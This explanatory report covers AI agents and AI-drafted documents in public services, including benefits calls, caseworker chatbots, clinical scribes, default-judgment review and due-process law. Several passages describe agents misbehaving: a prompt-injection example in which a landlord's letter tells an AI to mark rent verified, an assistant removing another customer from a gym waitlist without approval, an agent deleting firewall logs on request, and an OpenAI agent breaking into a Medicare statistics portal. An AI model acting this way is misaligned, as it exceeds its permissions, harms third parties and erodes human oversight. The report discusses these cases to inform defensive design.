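Kern Family Health Care, a health plan in Bakersfield, California, uses an AI agent, Angelica, to call members when their Medi-Cal coverage (California's Medicaid) is due for renewal. KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* reports that Angelica speaks more than 30 languages, answers questions, and books and reschedules appointments. When one member, Vanessa Barahona, had an appointment that clashed with her cleaning job, the agent found her another, and she renewed without losing coverage.

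People still do the work with the most serious consequences. The plan's staff help members complete their applications and check them, and county officials verify the information and decide who is eligible. Angelica's actions are small, but some could still do harm. Staff can easily undo a change to an appointment, but a member who is told the wrong deadline may lose her coverage before anyone realises. Staff would need a recording or transcript of the call to find out what she was told.

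Kern has spent about $370,000 on software from a startup called Careforce, and the agent has made more than 800,000 calls since late 2025, at about 46 cents a call. The plan estimates that the same calls would have taken 40 full-time workers and cost $2.4 million. That probably overstates the saving, because the plan might not have paid staff to make that many calls. The number of calls also doesn't show how many people answered.

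The plan reports that 94.9% of members due for renewal in April kept their coverage. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much Angelica contributed. The county also stationed workers at the plan's offices to help people finish their paperwork, which could account for some of the success.

Medi-Cal pays Kern to cover its members, so the plan has a financial reason to keep them enrolled. That usually suits the members too, but Mark Duggan, an economist at Stanford, told KFF Health News of a long-standing fear that insurers could use such software to cherry-pick patients. A plan could do this by calling the members who cost least to cover more often than the others. There is no evidence that Kern does this, and a regulator could check by comparing the agent's call log with the list of members due for renewal.

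### Permissions and confirmation

The six cyber security agencies advise giving each agent only the access it needs. For the food-aid application, that could mean letting the agent read one client's records during her appointment and fill in the form, but not submit it. If the caseworker selects the right record herself, the agent cannot open the file of another client with the same name.

Blocking an action is safer than telling the agent not to take it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass their instructions while pursuing a goal. An agent that works in a web browser may be able to click any button on the page, including "submit". An office that wants a person to submit the form should therefore require a separate login for that step.

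Permissions also need regular review. The agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. Staff review that access only when they install the agent. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool connected to it can then change contracts and approve payments. In a benefits office, a routine upgrade might let an agent that reads case files also update addresses, and an error or attack could then send someone's payment card to the wrong home.

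An agent can also harm people who aren't its users. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and couldn't reverse the removal. A confirmation prompt would have gone to the user, who stood to benefit, rather than to the customer who lost a place. The gym or public agency therefore needs its own limits on actions that affect third parties.

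Nava Labs warns that too many approval prompts lead tired caseworkers to accept whatever the agent suggests. An office could require confirmation only for steps that are hard to undo, such as submitting a declaration or closing a case, and let the agent fill in a postcode without asking. An undo button is a poor guide to which steps are reversible. Withdrawing an application may take one click, but the applicant could lose her original filing date.

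The agencies go further and say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this advice would rule out the Riverside pilot, even though a caseworker submitted every form, because benefit applications contain incomes and identity numbers. A less strict reading would allow such pilots but tightly limit the agent's access.

### When text in a document acts as an instruction

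A language model receives both its instructions and its source documents as text, so it can treat a sentence in a document as a command, a problem security researchers call prompt injection. For example, an applicant's file might include a landlord's letter with a line telling any AI system to mark the rent as verified. A caseworker would probably find the line suspicious, but an agent might follow it.

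An agent with permission to verify rent could change the case record because of text in a document, even if the writer didn't intend it. For example, an employer might write "please disregard the earlier payslip" for a human reader, and the agent could drop a payslip that the application still needs.

Software can filter incoming text for suspicious instructions and treat outside documents as less trustworthy than the office's own directions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call input controls only a partial remedy. Booth and colleagues ask for evidence on how to prevent these attacks and how to limit the damage when one succeeds. Narrow permissions help limit the damage, because an agent that has no permission to verify rent can't be made to change the record by instructions in the landlord's letter.

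### Identities and logs

If the agent works under the caseworker's login, the state's system will show that she entered $900 as the monthly income. Months later, nobody may be able to tell whether she or the agent misread the payslip. The six agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and digital keys, and keeping a register of what each agent has permission to do.

A useful log would also identify the person the agent was working for. In this case, it would show which agent read the payslip, what it entered, which caseworker had started the session, and who checked and submitted the form. The office could then trace the error and search for other applications where the same agent had treated two weeks' pay as a month's.

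Agents can produce logs too long and repetitive to use easily, and if several agents share a job, the evidence may be scattered across their logs. An agent also shouldn't be able to alter its own log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger with an agent that installs software updates. When a malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

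Standards for logging and authorising agents' actions are unsettled. Booth and colleagues are seeking public comment on how to make an agent's log tamper-proof and how to link each action to a person's authorisation. The project they propose would start with agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. At first, then, it wouldn't help a benefits agency check whether an applicant had approved an application sent by their personal AI agent.

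Even a complete log has limits as legal evidence. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that current technical systems can show that an agent had permission to act, but not whether someone validly granted it legal authority or who is responsible. They are promoting their own registration system as the solution, but the distinction still matters in the food-aid case, where a log could prove that the caseworker allowed the agent to submit the form without proving that the mother had agreed to the declaration.

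### The Medicare portal incident

An agent can also cause trouble for a public body that never deployed it. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had made the server carry out instructions without using an account or password. OpenAI says its own review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

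OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after searching records of its agents' activity. OpenAI didn't notify Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said an investigation would examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Services Australia could have saved about a day and a half by monitoring the inbox around the clock. For nearly eight weeks, neither organisation appears to have noticed what the agent had done, and OpenAI took another four weeks to send the email after documenting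 the incident.

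## Human review before sign-off

Institutions that use AI drafts usually promise that a person will check each one before it becomes official. The person who signs off adopts the draft as their own and takes formal responsibility for it. A signature shows that someone accepted the text, but not how carefully they read it. Experiments in which researchers know where the errors are give a better idea of what reviewers catch.

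### Why reviewers miss errors

Even careful people can accept a machine's output too readily, a tendency called automation bias. A doctor who found nothing wrong in her last forty drafts has some reason to expect nothing wrong in the next, and every check takes time. Writing a note herself would also make her ask what happened in the appointment, but when she reads a draft, she mostly asks whether each sentence looks right, so she can easily miss a plausible mistake.

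Biro and colleagues, who ran one of the scribe tests described earlier, also studied AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. Depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with it adequately, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. This was a simulation, and doctors may take more care with their own patients, though they would have less time.

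In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were more accurate when its first answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Making reviewers more suspicious would therefore prevent some mistakes and cause others, unless they can also tell good output from bad.

*For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, points out that omissions are harder to catch than fabrications because the reviewer must notice what is missing. To check properly, the reviewer has to reconstruct the conversation and compare it with the note, which is much of the work the scribe was supposed to save. An official who never met the claimant can't reconstruct the conversation from memory.

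An audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the fabrication, and the least experienced left it in. When the researchers checked the omissions against notes the physicians had written without AI, 21 of 36 also lacked the item missing from the AI draft. They took this as a sign that the missing details weren't critical. But physicians may simply tend to forget these details, in which case they would be unlikely to notice them missing from a draft.

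### How much doctors edit

Taylor, at the University of California, Davis, obtained the vendor's editing data for 960 of the notes in the scribe pilot. Physicians left 14.9% of them unedited, and in the median note they changed 9.0% of the words. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another.

These figures are poor evidence of how well anyone checked. Physicians had no concerns about roughly two-thirds of the drafts they assessed in the same pilot, so leaving one in seven untouched could be reasonable. A doctor may rewrite a third of a note only to adjust its style, while changing "do" to "don't" may alter the whole treatment. Changes over time may be more informative. Taylor suggests tracking the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes, because a shift could be an early sign that doctors are checking less carefully.

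The pilot's error counts don't measure what share of errors doctors miss, because they include only the errors that the reviewing physicians noticed. To measure that share, someone else would have to check the drafts against the recordings, or doctors would have to review drafts with known errors.

*For the record* cites a study of speech recognition notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review probably helps less with an AI scribe's notes, because more of their errors are omissions, while speech recognition mostly produces misheard words that a reader can see.

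### How many errors remain

The number of errors left after review equals the number in the drafts times the share that reviewers miss. Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 draft notes containing 120 fabrications and 180 omissions, which is close to Taylor's rates if each affected note has one error of that kind. Suppose also that doctors miss 20% of the fabrications and 60% of the omissions, and add no errors of their own. These percentages are assumptions, chosen only to reflect that omissions are harder to catch.

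| | Errors in the drafts | Share missed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 120 | 20% | 24 |
| Omissions | 180 | 60% | 108 |
| Total | 300 | 44% | 132 |

Review removes more than half of the errors, but the share that are omissions rises from 60% in the drafts to 82% in the signed notes. A clinic that looked only for invented statements could conclude that its records had fewer errors than they do.

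By the same arithmetic, a better product can fail to improve the record. If the vendor halves the fabrications to 60, but doctors check less in response and so miss 40% of them, 24 remain, the same number as before.

### What happened when a caseworkers' chatbot was wrong

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how incorrect chatbot suggestions affect caseworkers. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the food-aid programme, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Thirty-one caseworkers answered alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance to control how many were correct, from 53%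 for some caseworkers to 100% for others.

The caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the answers right on average. Suggestions that were at least 96% accurate raised this by 27 percentage points, and even the least accurate set, at 53% to 73%, raised it by eight.

Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those working without suggestions answered 38% correctly on average, and a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. The effect was worst on the easy questions, which at least 75% of unaided caseworkers answered correctly. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy on these by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers missed questions they would otherwise have got right.

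Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers couldn't tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between their estimate of its accuracy and its real accuracy was 0.04, where zero means no relationship. They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and there was no significant difference in how much they agreed with good and bad chatbots. This also hurt their accuracy when the chatbot was right, and caseworkers given perfect suggestions still got only 65% of the hard questions right.

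These results imply that the accuracy a chatbot needs depends on what its users already know. Across the 35 questions, a correct suggestion raised scores by about 35 points and a wrong one lowered them by 18, so a chatbot would have to be right about a third of the time to avoid lowering scores overall. On the easy questions, a wrong suggestion lowered scores by around 50 points and a correct one could raise them by at most 25, so the chatbot would have to be right at least two-thirds of the time. A mediocre chatbot is therefore more likely to harm the work of experienced staff than that of new recruits.

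The researchers asked participants not to consult other sources, so the trial shows how well people judge an answer without looking it up. Almost 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check, although the researchers suspect this reflects real working conditions. The participants advise applicants but don't decide who is eligible, which is up to officials at the agency.

Nava's chatbot, which inspired the trial, does link its answers to official sources. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, report on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, asking 14 questions each on average, and use declined over time. The widely reported 40% improvement in accuracy comes from the trial, which used prepared suggestions, so it doesn't measure how much the chatbot helped caseworkers in the pilot.

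### Checking default judgments with source-linked output

A court can enter a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so the court's staff are usually the only people who might look for faults in the creditor's papers. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average 55 pages.

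In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first audited this human review in 188 cases where the court had already granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys and collects unpaid debts. Three law students independently checked each case, taking 14 minutes on average, and the majority view settled each point.

The audit found that the court should have refused 4% of the judgments outright, for example because the debt was too old to sue over. It also found that 10% were for too much money and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. The court reviews as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, so a 4% rate would mean about 1,200 judgments a year that it should have refused. No AI system contributed to these mistakes, and they show how poor hurried human review can be.

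The researchers then built an assistant with source-linked output, in which each statement points to the passage in the original document that supports it. For each requirement, the software finds the relevant pages and a language model copies out the quotations or tables that matter. The software searches the file for each of these and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining passages. If the assistant gives 4 December 2022 as the date of the last payment, the reviewer can open the page and see the sentence highlighted. The search removes invented quotations, but the model can still misunderstand real ones.

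In the experiment, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. They got about 94% correct, compared with about 88% without it, so they made almost half as many mistakes. They were also 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement.

| What the court should have done | Reviews of such cases | Students caught it without AI | Students caught it with AI |
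|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| Reduced the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Required a correction first | 44 | 86% | 89% |

The improvement in the first row is one case (nine out of 11 instead of eight), and the improvement in the second row is six cases. Much of the overall improvement came from the students raising fewer false alarms about paperwork.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but sometimes relied on it too much. For most requirements, students with the assistant accepted a wrong recommendation in a few cases that students without it got right. Worledge and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is hard to eliminate, although the gains from following correct recommendations were larger than these losses. The experiment lasted four hours. A clerk who has used the assistant for months might check its citations less often, or might learn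 where it tends to go wrong.

More time and a checklist, as well as AI, may explain the good reviewing in this study. Even the students without AI caught eight of 11 cases that the court should have refused. The court had refused none of a random sample of just over 90 requests on the grounds studied, although six had faults that serious. The students had more than twice as much time per case and an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks. A court could try both without buying any software. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court to test whether the assistant also helps experienced staff under normal pressure.

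### What the better designs have in common

In Los Angeles, source links helped most when an answer was much quicker to confirm than to find. A reviewer might need several minutes to find the date of the last payment in 55 pages, but only seconds to confirm it on a highlighted page. Students with the assistant made 47% fewer errors on that requirement and took 34% less time than those without it. The assistant helped less with tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning, and both groups missed half of the few ownership faults.

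The list of requirements also helped reviewers notice omissions. If a file contains no evidence of the debtor's address, the question about the address is still on the screen and someone has to answer it. A clinic could similarly ask the doctor to confirm allergies and any medicines the patient has stopped taking. But no list can anticipate everything a patient may say.

Links alone do little to help a reader notice omissions, since a passage the summary leaves out has no link. Highlighting the original document may work better because the reader still has the whole text. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, whereas AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A reader in a hurry could still skip whatever the software didn't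 highlight.

The way a system presents its recommendation can also affect whether people catch its errors. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal social media posts and choose the law each post broke. One group saw a single AI recommendation with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI. When the AI favoured the wrong law, 74% of the people who saw competing arguments still chose correctly, compared with 46% of those who saw one recommendation. The AI's errors did the most harm when they were nearly right.

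When the AI was right, people who saw the competing arguments took a median of 236 seconds to decide, compared with 204 for those who saw the single recommendation. In those cases, 82% of them chose correctly, compared with 87% for the single recommendation, a difference small enough to be chance. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the single recommendation produces more correct answers overall only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The participants weren't legal professionals, so the threshold for a caseworker or clerk could be quite different.

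Warnings are a cheaper option, but Gosciak and colleagues report limited evidence that they work, and a warning can also discourage people from accepting correct suggestions. The researchers are now testing whether word-for-word citations from policy documents make caseworkers more accurate.

### When checking uses up the time saved

Suppose an interview transcript takes an hour to read, and an AI summary of it contains 30 statements. If the official needs two minutes to find the basis for each statement in the transcript, checking the summary also takes an hour. Caseworkers in the Home Office's pilot had this problem even though specialists had already screened their summaries. With source links, each check might take 20 seconds and the whole summary ten minutes. But the official would be checking only whether the statements are accurate. To find out what is missing, she would still have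 to spend an hour reading the transcript.

A trial in Colorado shows how editing can have the same effect. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool for officials who decide unemployment claims. The tool drafts the follow-up questions that officials send to a worker and an employer who disagree about why a job ended. Eight officials worked through historical claims, alternating weeks with and without the tool. Quality reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing which ones AI had helped to write.

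All eight officials found the tool useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewers saw no overall difference in quality. The tool sped up claims that were already quick, but on complicated ones the officials spent the time they had saved editing the draft.

The trial may understate what the tool could do in a busy office. The officials had no backlog and knew they were being studied, and the questionnaires they wrote without AI were better than those the agency had originally sent. Two officials said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and both wrote better questionnaires with it. Magesh and colleagues think the tool could make decisions more consistent by helping weaker staff catch up, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from only two people.

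Research on patient messages also finds small or uncertain time savings. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing and editing might offset. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff extra text to look at for no benefit. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such drafts, reports that many clinicians nevertheless feel less burdened, but describes the measured time savings as inconsistent. How staff feel about a tool is therefore weak evidence that it saves time, and even weaker evidence that they are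 checking its output well.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that governments shouldn't rely on human review as they do. He says people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system, since the agency can point to the reviewer as the safeguard and later blame her for the system's mistakes. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and then get public approval, before it uses the system.

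Green wrote before agencies had adopted today's language models, but the newer experiments largely support his first criticism. The caseworkers in Los Angeles couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one, and for each error in Biro's study, most of the physicians failed to fix it.

Unreliable human review is still worth having if it improves on both a person working alone and a machine with no reviewer. In the default-judgment experiment, students with the assistant were more accurate than students without it on all seven requirements, and slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six. The differences from the assistant alone may be due to chance, but they suggest that a reviewer can correct some of a system's errors even while missing others.

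This reply works for Los Angeles because someone measured the results there. It doesn't help an agency that only says a person checks everything, and in that case Green's argument is stronger. The same reviewer can do well with ten minutes and highlighted evidence but badly with two minutes and only a recommendation. An agency that relies on review should have to show that review works with its own system and workload.

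### Auditing a random sample

An agency can find out what its reviewers miss by having someone else compare a random sample of signed documents with the original sources. Complaints alone won't reveal much. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's argument that appeals expose only a small fraction of an agency's errors, so the agency has to monitor its own accuracy continuously.

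A small audit can easily miss a problem. If 1% of documents contain an error, a random sample of 50 has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of containing no errors. An agency would need to check 299 documents to have at least a 95% chance of finding one.

That calculation assumes the auditor recognises every error. If she notices only half, which is plausible for omissions, the agency needs about 598 documents. Finding one error is also weak evidence of how common errors are, so an agency that wants a precise error rate, or a separate rate for people who used an interpreter, needs an even larger sample.

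If the agency keeps the unedited AI drafts, the auditor can compare each draft with the signed version and the source. She can then see which errors the reviewer removed and which remain, and estimate the share the reviewer missed. For clinical notes, she would have to do this before the scribe company deletes the recording.

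## Notice, reasons and the right to contest

The person a file describes can often spot an error that a reviewer would miss. An asylum applicant who told her interviewer that the police kept asking about her brother's political party would notice if a summary left that out. But she can object only if someone shows her the summary, tells her why she lost or lets her speak to whoever decides. Procedural law guarantees some of these protections, but most of its rules apply when an official makes a decision, and AI systems now do much of their work before that point.

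### What due process requires in the United States

American governments owe people due process before taking away their property. This chiefly means notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Daw and colleagues note that courts have counted welfare benefits as property for this purpose since Goldberg v. Kelly in 1970.

In that case, New York City stopped welfare payments before offering recipients a full hearing. The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first, because an eligible family might have nothing to live on while it waited. The city had to give recipients its reasons and let them speak in person, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they had one. An impartial official then had to decide from the evidence at the hearing and explain the result. Written objections weren't enough, partly because many recipients couldn't write well enough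 to argue their case.

Six years later, in Mathews v. Eldridge, the Court declined to require a hearing before the government stopped someone's disability benefits. It weighed three factors, which courts still use:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much further safeguards would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

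George Eldridge lost partly because disability benefits don't depend on poverty, so recipients might have other money to live on. The evidence was also mostly doctors' reports, which an official can assess on paper. And recipients could respond before the agency stopped the benefit. The agency sent them its provisional view with a summary of the main evidence, and their representatives could see the whole file. The Court therefore accepted a paper procedure in which people could correct the summary before the agency acted. An agency that doesn't show people its AI summaries would find it harder to rely on that ruling.

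Both cases concerned people who already received benefits. The Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants have the same constitutional protection, which matters for systems like Michigan's that flag cases before approval. The rules of SNAP, the food-aid programme, do give applicants a right to a hearing.

### A benefit stopped after an AI flag

Suppose a state uses AI to compare payslips with the income limit for food aid. One mother earns $900 every two weeks, or $1,950 a month. The system reads the $900 as weekly pay and flags her income as $3,900 a month. A caseworker glances at the payslip, agrees and stops her benefit.

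Over a year, the state stops benefits for 1,000 households in this way, and 100 of those decisions are wrong. Each household had been receiving $300 a month in food aid. A household that is wrongly cut off and doesn't object in time loses two months of aid, or $600, before someone corrects the mistake.

SNAP rules generally require ten days' notice before a benefit stops, and a household that asks for a hearing within that time keeps its benefit until the decision. The quality of the letter therefore affects whether a household objects in time. She may assume that the rules have changed if the letter says only that her income is over the limit, but she can see what went wrong if it gives the $3,900 figure, names the payslip and shows the calculation. The table assumes that 20 of the 100 wrongly affected households would object in time after the vague letter and 60 after the detailed one.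 It allows five minutes of staff time for each detailed letter and two hours for each hearing, at $40 an hour.

| Procedure before the benefit stops | Wrongful stops prevented | Food aid wrongly lost | Extra staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague letter | 20 of 100 | $48,000 | None |
| Detailed letter | 60 of 100 | $24,000 | About $3,300 |
| Hearing in all 1,000 cases | 90 of 100 | $6,000 | $80,000 |

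The private interest is strong, as it was in Goldberg, because these families need the money for food. There is a good case for requiring the detailed letter, since it halves the loss at little cost. A compulsory hearing for everyone is harder to justify because it costs far more and Goldberg only requires hearings for people who want them. But judges don't simply compare dollar amounts when they apply Mathews, and missing $600 of food can harm a family by much more than that amount.

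The result also depends on the error rate. If only ten of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, the detailed letter would prevent six wrongful stops instead of 60, and the vague letter would prevent two of those six. Michigan hasn't disclosed how often its flags are wrong, so a judge would have little basis for estimating the risk there.

Even a detailed letter can hide the system's part in a decision. Suppose the caseworker responds to the flag by asking for a letter from the mother's employer, and she can't get one in time. The state then tells her, truthfully, that she failed to provide a document. The misread payslip never appears in the reasons, so she may spend her hearing explaining why her employer was slow.

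Courts have dealt with faulty automation in benefits before. Daw and colleagues cite Barry v. Lyon, in which Michigan automatically disqualified people from food aid if they matched records of outstanding arrest warrants, a condition that federal law didn't contain. The federal appeals court also found the notices inadequate because they didn't explain the disqualification well enough for people to contest it. The problem was relatively easy to fix, since ending the matching removed the extra condition. When an AI system influences which documents a caseworker asks for, there is no such rule for a court to strike down.

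### The English duty of fairness

English judges require public bodies to act fairly even when no statute sets out a procedure. In the 1993 Doody case, about how long life prisoners should serve, the country's highest court held that people usually can't argue their side effectively without knowing the gist of the case against them.

In February 2026, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson applied this duty to two Home Office asylum tools, one that summarises interviews and one that searches country information. Their opinion, Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, concludes that applicants have a right to know whether and how officials are using AI in their case, and to receive the summaries. The argument is strongest for interview summaries, because the applicant supplied the information and is well placed to correct it. The Home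 Office does not tell applicants about the tools or show them the summaries. The barristers think this is probably unlawful.

A campaign group commissioned the opinion, which isn't a court ruling. But one precedent it cites shows that fairness can apply to material that only prepares a decision. In Eisai v. NICE (2008), a drug company wanted to test the spreadsheet model behind official advice on its Alzheimer's drug. The public body had supplied a version that the company could read but not run, and the Court of Appeal held that fairness required the working version. A drug company can employ experts to examine a model, but an asylum applicant can check an account of her own interview without such expertise, although she may need an interpreter.

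The barristers also rely on the rule that an official must personally consider all the relevant evidence. If a summary omits the questions about the brother's party and the caseworker relies on the summary, nobody with the power to decide has considered those questions, even though the software processed the whole transcript. A decision based on an inaccurate summary could also be unlawful because it contains a material error of fact.

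However, the barristers accept that no such problem arises if the caseworker properly considers all the original material. In February, they could find no clear guidance requiring this. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament in April that caseworkers must read all the evidence, which weakens this part of the barristers' case.

English law also requires officials to make reasonable enquiries before they act. The barristers argue that, before adopting the tools, the Home Office therefore had to measure how often they were wrong, whether they affected the quality of decisions and whether they were biased. The department's later checks of 203 summaries partly answer this for the interview tool. For the policy tool, the barristers found only a measure of caseworkers' confidence in its accuracy and no count of its errors.

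The Home Office maintains that applicants don't need to know. In a reply to a freedom of information request, quoted in the opinion, it described the summary as an additional aid that doesn't replace the caseworker's review of the full transcript. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Norris said more broadly, "No process and/or tooling details are currently released to asylum claimants". He said the introduction of AI hadn't changed this.

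His position has some merit. Nobody would expect the Home Office to send an applicant a caseworker's notes on a long interview. As Illingworth points out, she can correct the interview record itself, and she receives reasons if the claim fails. But a caseworker writes notes after reading the transcript. He can see the summary first, and it can influence what he looks for in the transcript. A fault in the tool's instructions could also affect thousands of claims.

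EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports that Open Rights Group believes the opinion opens the way to challenges by individual applicants. These could be difficult without access to the AI summaries. The High Court must generally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct, and an applicant who has never seen the summary will struggle to explain what she would have corrected.

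### When does preparing a decision count as making one?

Under Goldberg and the English cases, courts consider whether a person had a fair chance to respond. Newer rules on automation usually give the affected person specific rights only if a machine contributed enough to the decision. Otherwise, she has to rely on the general law, which may not require anyone to disclose that a machine was used. A tool that summarises a file for an official can therefore fall outside the newer rules even if its errors affect the result.

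The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice had to decide whether this restriction covered a credit score. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA said it only produced the score and the lender made the decision.

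The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. In consumer lending, a low enough score almost always led to refusal. The Court was also concerned that borrowers would lack protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. They would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender wouldn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell them.

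The same gap exists with an asylum summary. The caseworker who signs the refusal can't explain why the model left out a passage, and the applicant has no right under the automation rules to ask anyone else. But an ordinary summary probably isn't a decision under SCHUFA because, unlike a credit score, it usually doesn't predict how a person will behave or point towards a particular answer. Two caseworkers could read the same summary and disagree about the claim. A summary that said the applicant's account was inconsistent would come closer to being a decision.

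An experiment could help to settle how strongly officials rely on a summary. A researcher could give caseworkers the same transcript with one of two summaries, only one of which mentions the brother's party. If 60% granted asylum after reading one version and 30% after reading the other, that would be strong evidence that the summary influenced their decisions. The Home Office's pilot wasn't designed to measure this.

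A numerical flag is closer to SCHUFA's score. If benefits staff stopped payments in nearly every case that the software rated high-risk, a court could reasonably treat the rating as the decision. A rating that only determines which files staff open first has much less influence on the outcome.

SCHUFA doesn't bind British courts, because the Court of Justice gave the ruling after the UK had left the EU. Since February 2026, under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a significant decision has counted as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. The person affected must then receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply when such decisions use sensitive data, which most asylum claims contain (political opinions, for example). The Home Office therefore has a legal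 as well as a political reason to insist that caseworkers decide. Its claim is plausible if they study the transcript, but much less so if they only skim it to confirm the summary.

### The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine asylum applications. It also includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. A system that summarizes asylum interviews or court files could easily fit these descriptions.

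But the Act exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption can apply to systems that perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, or a task that only prepares for an assessment. The Act's introductory text gives indexing, searching, translation and text processing as examples of preparatory work. A system that profiles people can't use the exemption, so software that scores households by risk probably wouldn't qualify.

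A developer could describe a summariser as text processing, and an applicant's lawyer could answer that choosing which facts an official reads first materially influences the outcome. Given the text's purpose, I think the lawyer has the better argument when the summary covers contested evidence, but the examples favour the developer. The case for exemption would be much stronger for a tool that only marks where each topic appears in the transcript. The British barristers suggest a similar tool as an alternative to the Home Office's summaries, because it would send the caseworker to the applicant's own words.

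Authorities that use a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people they are using it. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision based on its output can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties depend on the system's classification, so they do not apply to a summariser that qualifies for the exemption.

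An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for these uses to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so people probably can't rely on it before then either.

### Federal rules on high-impact AI

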